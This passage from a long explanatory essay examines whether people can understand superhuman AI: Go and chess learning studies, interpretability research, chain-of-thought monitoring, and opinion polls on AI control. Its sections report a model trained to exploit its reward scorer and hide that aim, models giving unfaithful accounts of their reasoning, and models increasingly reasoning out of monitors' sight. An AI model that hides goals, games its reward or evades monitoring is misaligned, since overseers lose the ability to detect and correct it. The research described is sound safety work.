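If AI could find cures sooner by working alone, some patients might die while researchers tried to keep up. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their labels do not restrict which treatments doctors may use, so a drug that succeeds in trials can reach patients at once while others study how it works. This answers the objection for finished treatments.

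It does not fully answer the objection for research still under way. Scientists who must understand a method before they adopt it will sometimes work more slowly than an AI that can proceed without waiting. Heidari and Mohseni's exception for research with exceptional stakes would prevent some of these delays, and people would still decide the goals and what the results mean for them. But many delays would be too small to qualify. Suppose the test delays 50 treatments by six months each, and each treatment would save 200 lives a year. No single delay looks exceptional, but together they result in 5,000 deaths.

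Heidari and Mohseni also reply that people who cannot explain a treatment may fail to predict its harms, and that a society that cannot rebuild the systems it relies on may not survive their failure. The scurvy outbreak supports the first point. But nobody yet knows whether such failures would kill more people than slower research would, and the answer probably differs between fields. It depends partly on how quickly doctors would notice a failure and whether they could reverse the harm.

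The objection therefore justifies letting some medical researchers proceed without understanding why a treatment works, but it does little to justify giving up the search for an explanation. Funders could support the use of AI to find treatments that trials can test quickly and safely, and pay separate teams to explain the ones that work. They would have to protect the budget for explanation, because a company has little reason to spend money finding out why a drug works once it knows that it does.

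## Whether people can learn what the machines know

Paying people to explain a machine's discoveries makes sense only if people can understand those discoveries. They might want to learn about the machine's subject, such as why a chess move is good, or about how the machine reaches its answers. Board games provide the longest record of people trying to learn a subject from a machine that is better at it, because machines have outplayed the best humans at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016.

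### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They graded each move with KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. For each position, KataGo picked its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The player's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52% chance when KataGo's gave 55% scored 97.

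The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs followed. A typical move improved by about 0.6 percentage points. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, so against an opponent who had not improved, the gains would add up to roughly 18 points by move 60.

Players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it produced a sequence that had never appeared in their records. After 2016, novel moves suddenly came earlier in each game, although they should come later as the records grow. Novel moves also improved, from scoring about 0.6 points lower than other moves before superhuman AI to only about 0.1 points lower afterwards.

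The study has no comparison group, because the change affected every professional. Even so, it is hard to think of anything except AI that would have improved play so abruptly after six decades of little progress.

### Whether the players learned reasons or copied moves

A player could score well by memorising the machine's moves without knowing why they work. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent departed from the machine's line.

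The players were therefore not just repeating long memorised sequences, but they could still have been copying on a smaller scale. Separate battles can take place in each corner of a Go board, so a player can recognise the position in one corner even when the board as a whole is new, and answer with a memorised move.

*How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the sceptical view. A commenter on the essay summarises the evidence as showing that play has improved only before move 60, where people can imitate AI, and not in the later fighting that often decides the game. If players understood the moves they copied, some of the benefit should last beyond the memorised part. Another commenter suggests that the opening may be where people can learn most from AI. Both explanations fit the existing data. Researchers could help to distinguish them by using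 artificial positions with no familiar patterns to test players who have studied with AI to different degrees.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* says that Go professionals train daily with programs such as KataGo and copy the moves they suggest. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. Even players at this level do not understand all of AI's moves, according to an article by Michelle Kim quoted in the forum post *Article - AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (towforce, 2026). Lee Sedol told Kim that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

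People can also understand something about Go that a superhuman program plays badly. In 2022, researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. It found that KataGo often failed to defend a large group of its stones when an opponent slowly surrounded it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023. Most amateurs would have seen the danger, because they know why a surrounded group dies. Knowing the reasons behind good moves therefore has a practical benefit, which people would have lost if they had learned Go only by imitating KataGo.

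### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people ideas that no human had described. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. When it considers a move, it explores many possible continuations, and its network turns every position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a set of weights v, as many of them zero as possible, for which

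v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, where z is the list of numbers for a position and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, suppose the lists are (2, 5, 1) for the preferred position and (2, 1, 3) for the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 and 1, so the second number may reflect something AlphaZero was aiming for. Schut and colleagues call such a set of weights a concept.

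Most of the concepts they found were not useful for teaching, so they filtered them twice:

- **Could another machine learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Was it new to people?** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

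Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each without being told what the concepts were. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
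| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging but thin evidence. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so chance is a more serious possibility than they suggest. The later puzzles may also have been easier. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

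One puzzle shows what it would mean to learn the reason for a machine's move. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pushed pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. A player who knows this can tell when to use the plan.

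The grandmasters could often explain individual plans like this one, but neither they nor the researchers could say precisely what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts roughly and warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use the concepts without being able to define them, much as people learn to recognise a composer's style.

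People could learn more easily from machines if the machines mostly reinvented human ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which do more to determine the move. The deeper layers may represent concepts people lack, or they may discard information no longer needed to choose a move.

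### Finding features inside a language model

Chess researchers can at least measure whether a move is good. Language models do so many different things that researchers first need to find out what a model is representing at all. One difficulty is that a single number inside the network often responds to several unrelated subjects, because the network represents more ideas than it has numbers by using combinations of them. A common method for separating these ideas has four steps:

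1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the numbers in one layer.
2. Train a second, simpler network to rebuild each list of numbers by adding together a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each pattern is called a feature.
3. Read the passages in which a feature is most active and guess what it represents.
4. Strengthen or weaken the feature and see whether the model's output changes as the guess predicts.

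In 2024, Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it enough, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

The next task is to trace how features combine to produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a stand-in built from features, then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the ones after it. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had identified the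 state as an intermediate step.

### How much these explanations cover

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that even when it succeeded, it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. In a companion paper, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues reported that when a stand-in of this kind ran on its own, it chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. To explain a particular answer, they added corrections that made the stand-in match the model exactly, but nobody knew what the corrections represented.

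The missing parts can matter a great deal. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI rebuilt the numbers in one part of GPT-4 from a dictionary of 16 million features. When they ran the model with the rebuilt numbers, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Tracing is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words, and each diagram explained a single token of output. At two hours per token, explaining a 200-token answer would take ten 40-hour weeks. Automation can reduce this time, but AI agents can produce millions of tokens on a single project.

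Another approach is to build models that are easier to understand. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues trained small models in which almost all the weights were zero, so each part had few connections. The mechanisms behind simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. But these models needed far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so a company that used them for its best products would fall behind its competitors.

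Partial explanations can still be useful. An engineer checking whether a model relies on a patient's race does not need to understand how it writes poetry. But simpler tools sometimes work better. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers detected harmful requests better than classifiers built from features, and the team made research on features a lower priority.

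### Checking an explanation, especially one written by AI

A plausible label for a feature may be wrong. For instance, a feature that seems to represent dishonesty might respond only to courtroom scenes. Researchers can test the label by using it to predict when the feature will be active in new text, or by changing the feature and observing the effect. Both tests are better than rereading the passages that suggested the label, because researchers chose the label to fit those passages.

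No team of people can label millions of features, so researchers increasingly ask AI to do it. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. To score an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of a passage, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activity. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Jing Huang and colleagues later tested the explanations GPT-4 was most confident about and found that even these had high error rates.

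A label can also score well without describing anything the model learned. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found features in untrained networks with random weights, and the AI-written labels for those features scored about as well as labels for features in trained networks.

A stronger test is to hide something in a model and see whether investigators can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim. Those three could examine the model's training data and internal workings as well as talk to it, while the team that failed could only talk to it. Such tests measure how often a method finds a known problem, as planting errors does for human reviewers, but real problems may be harder to find.

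The worry about AI-written explanations becomes more serious when the machine understands things people do not. Suppose an AI explains why another AI recommended a drug, and no chemist can follow the explanation. People could test whether the explanation correctly predicts which patients benefit. If it did, they would have verified the explanation without understanding it. They might also have to trust the explaining AI to report problems honestly, including any it shares with the other AI.

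AI explanations can still be useful, since experts can often follow an argument they could not have found, as they did when they simplified an AI proof about 3SUM. An AI can also break a long explanation into steps that people can check separately. Such explanations reach their limit when no one can understand the whole by checking the steps.

### Reasoning that models write out

Reading what a model writes before it answers is much easier than tracing features. A language model performs a fixed number of layers of calculation for each token. If a problem needs more successive steps than that, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it to produce later tokens, much as a person does long division on paper. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, argued that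 it gives people a valuable but fragile way to notice when a model intends to misbehave.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning exposed problems better than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The leading models it tested were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

Written reasoning can still leave out what influenced an answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two. When the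 researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Leading models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in December 2026. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but errors in them alone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

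OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, helps explain the change. Models that had become better at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, could also reason better without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to network design had the same effect. The progress that makes models more capable can therefore also make their reasoning less visible, even if companies do not want that. Wang and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

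Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI was reassured by the finding that models were surprisingly bad at this when asked, since it suggested that they might also struggle to hide things in their reasoning. By December, UK AISI had found that recent models were better at controlling the text when asked. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this ability. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

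This matters less to someone learning mathematics from a model than to someone supervising one. A mathematician can ask for a proof afterwards and check it, however the model found it. But a supervisor who wants to know why an agent deleted a file cannot rely on an explanation written afterwards, which may be sensible but unrelated to the actual cause. Interpretability might one day reveal that cause, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) judges that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

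Companies could slow the trend by choosing designs that need to write out more of their reasoning, or by using a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons silently. Either choice would usually cost more for the same ability. Outsiders would also need to know how much reasoning had become invisible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report this, and that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report it to the EU's AI Office. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the position paper.

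### Signs of catching up or falling behind

Human understanding can grow and still fall behind machine ability. Shin and colleagues graded every move with the same program and found that professionals moved closer to that fixed standard, but the best Go programs continued to improve. A useful measure therefore has to compare growth in human understanding with growth in machine ability.

In games, people would be catching up if players who studied with AI played better in positions where no memorised pattern applied, and could explain what change to the position would make a move fail. In mathematics, people would be catching up if the time between an AI proof and the first complete human explanation shrank even as the proofs became harder. A growing backlog of unexplained proofs would mean that people were falling behind.

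One good sign of progress in understanding the machines themselves would be researchers using an explanation to predict a failure before anyone had seen it, which is much harder than explaining one afterwards. It would also be encouraging if researchers could explain a growing share of the answers from each year's best model, rather than from an old one.

The gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain is wide. The Dallas example, one of the clearest explanations published in 2025, covers two steps of reasoning that a schoolchild could do. By the end of 2026, a model could solve a problem that would take a strong student 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. If researchers could trace how it did so and use what they found to predict which similar problems it would get wrong, that would be strong evidence that interpretability was catching up.

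## Surveys: what the public and specialists want

Societies have to decide how far to rely on leading AI models even though researchers cannot yet explain most of what those models do. Many polls bear on that decision, but most recent ones cover only the United States. Americans overwhelmingly want humans to control AI. It is less clear whether they would object to a machine that outthinks them but does what they want.

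Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Of these, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally excited and concerned. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared this poll with four others that used random samples. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Pew offered a middle answer, which many people chose. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% more harm.

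People outside the United States are often less worried about AI, so American polls are a poor guide to what people worldwide want. Pew asked its question in 25 countries in early 2025, and the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's online samples in China are more urban and educated than the population, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

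### Whether machines should surpass people

Groups with a position on AI policy paid for some of the most direct survey questions about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the Statement on Superintelligence, commissioned *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) from Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The AI Policy Institute ran its own poll for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer poll by Bryson Gillette.

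Two other polls asked about the pace of development: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

| Poll | Who answered | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How, if at all, should companies develop AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all thinking? | 30% never; 34% only once someone confirms that it is safe and controllable; 16% at a normal business pace or faster |
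| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Do you agree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it? | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, reported by Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters | Do you support or oppose companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Which of four options should US companies follow? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety; 47% slow down |
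| AP-NORC, October 2026, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slowly |

These results are much better evidence that people want to keep decision authority than that they want to keep cognitive primacy. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, only the 30% who answered "never" clearly objected to being outthought by machines. The 34% who wanted proof of safety would apparently accept a smarter machine if people could control it. Someone who looked forward to superintelligence could also agree with the AI Policy Institute's statement, since the statement is only against building such a machine before its makers can control it.

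The 58% who opposed superintelligence outright are harder to interpret. In the same poll, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it, so many may have opposed it for that reason. A pollster could test this by asking whether people would still oppose a superintelligent machine that humans were certain to control.

Few Americans seem to reject AI on principle. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), about half disagreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits. But 59% at least somewhat agreed that using it in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". Promises of abundance may not reassure them. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 people, which found that Americans do not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable.

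### Who should decide

About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier operation. For each of these decisions, about half would not allow any use of AI.

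People agree less about which humans should be in charge. When the Future of Life Institute's poll asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked ahead of technology companies. But people who knew least about AI put the companies first. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar mixture in a Fox News poll. Eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI.

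Human control of AI does not reassure everyone either. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

### Accuracy or an explanation

Researchers can only find out whether people would rely on a system nobody can explain by making them give something up for an explanation. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies that did this with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain.

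They first asked how important it was that people could understand an AI's decision, even if the AI was accurate. Participants thought this mattered a great deal for reviewing parole and much less for organising photographs. In another study, the researchers varied the stakes of the same task, such as allocating vaccines, and people wanted an explanation more when the stakes were higher.

The researchers then had participants use a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people preferred accuracy, and they preferred it more strongly when the stakes were high, even though high stakes also made them value explanations more.

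The stakes shifted this choice only slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations when each person saw both high and low stakes and by 0.06 in a larger study where each person saw only one. The slider also favoured accuracy, because an AI that is always wrong is useless however well anyone can explain it. Even so, the published figures imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people were probably willing to give up some accuracy to keep some explanation.

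How much people want explanations may depend more on the type of decision than on the stakes. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries, in which members of the public discussed this trade-off at length. They valued explanations less in health care than in other areas. Jurors who favoured explanations said they help people learn, improve their prospects and find biases. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, while a patient mostly needs the right diagnosis.

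Patients want a doctor involved when AI is used in their care. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) had about 1,000 Danes choose between imaginary hospitals that used AI in different ways. Their choices depended most on whether a doctor kept final responsibility, then on whether the AI's decisions were explainable. In a newer American survey, accuracy mattered most, but a doctor's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026).

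Many people would therefore accept an opaque medical system if it were accurate and a doctor remained responsible. They may overestimate how much the doctor protects them, since the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment accepted most of the AI's wrong ratings.

### What specialists think

AI researchers are more optimistic than the public. They know more about AI than most people, but their careers also depend on it. Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024 and found that 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. A survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that 70% of its 475 respondents, mostly academics, opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until full safety and control mechanisms exist. Public opinion is close to the reverse, although stopping research is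 a bigger step than not building a finished system.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of researchers to cover both control and opacity. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading conferences. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The survey dates from October 2023, so views may have changed since, and about 85% of those invited did not take part.

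Elon University has asked a broader group of experts about human agency. In a 2023 report with Pew, 56% of 540 experts expected that by 2035 companies would not design AI to let people easily control most decisions that use it. The experts chose whether to respond, so the percentage describes only them. Elon's 2026 canvass collected more than 200 essays on how people can stay resilient as AI changes their lives. In one, the futurist Spitz (2026) argues that AI can displace human judgment without general intelligence, just by handling complex systems better than people do, and that people's reliance on it could then "slip easily into dependence". The canvass invited such answers by asking what new vulnerabilities might arise. The essays are useful for their arguments but not for measuring how common a view is.

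The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" has the same limitation. It had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, all from companies building leading AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

The letter asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who opposes slowing down now could still sign it. The signatures show that many people at these companies, including some of the most senior, take the problem seriously. But the signatories are not a sample of employees, so the letter cannot be used to calculate what share agree. People who did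 not sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or worried about their jobs. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that AI workers keep quiet about safety concerns because they fear for their reputations.

### What people do

More than a billion people use AI, and worrying about it does not seem to stop them. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of Americans had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI. An Ipsos poll described in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* found that 63% of adults were nervous about AI products and 63% expected to use AI more.

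People can consistently use AI and support limits on it. Drivers can support speed limits, and someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe while opposing the use of AI to decide who gets parole. One person who stops using AI does almost nothing to slow its development and may fall behind colleagues. Nearly a third of employed people in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use it. Using AI is therefore weak evidence that someone would reject a rule that applied to everyone.

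How people vote is better evidence of how much they care. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may not have meant "likely" literally, or may have thought politicians could do little about the risk. Either way, a politician who ignored their fears would probably not have lost many votes.

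Use of AI may also be a poor sign of informed consent. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right on average, about what they would get by guessing, yet 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works.

### How far to trust the polls

The AI Policy Institute's poll shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of respondents chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. Anyone who quoted only the first result could claim that most voters want a ban. The 42-point difference is ten times the poll's stated margin of error, which covers chance variation in who answers but not the effect of the question.

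Smaller differences between questions also affect results. Pew found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but only 19% thought the pace was about right, compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. When a poll does not offer that answer, some people with no opinion will choose another. Wording affects specialists' answers too. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of disaster rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause, although a disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than a disaster from any cause.

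Some polls also recruit people who volunteer to take surveys, often for small rewards. The AI Policy Institute did this, and Rutgers did not use a random sample either. Weighting can make such a group match the population in age or education, but it cannot remove people who click without reading. Roser cites a volunteer poll on another subject in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

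Most people have no settled opinion about superintelligence, so their answers may depend on what the pollster tells them. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey first read a description of superhuman AI, then rated possible benefits, such as ending disease, and risks, such as extinction. They had more to consider than respondents to most polls, but the pollster chose which benefits and risks to list. Opinions can also follow party politics. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Support for strict regulation was similar in both parties, so it may reflect more stable views.

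The desire for human control is the most reliable finding, because it appears in different kinds of polls and among supporters of both parties. Estimates of how many people want a ban, or would accept a safe superintelligence, are much less reliable.

### What majority opinion can justify

A majority can be badly wrong. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, though there was nothing wrong with such marriages. Similarly, the popularity of superintelligence does not determine whether it would safely save billions of lives or destroy humanity.

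Public opinion matters more for deciding whether anyone has the right to build a superintelligent machine. A company that builds one imposes the risk on everyone, including people who never buy its products, so it needs a better justification than its own confidence.

A poll cannot count as humanity's consent or refusal. It records quick answers, usually from one country, and respondents do not have to live with the result as voters do. Citizens' juries avoid some of these problems because their members can hear from experts on both sides and change their minds. A government considering an irreversible step, such as giving machines permanent control of an essential service, could convene several juries and then put the decision to a vote.
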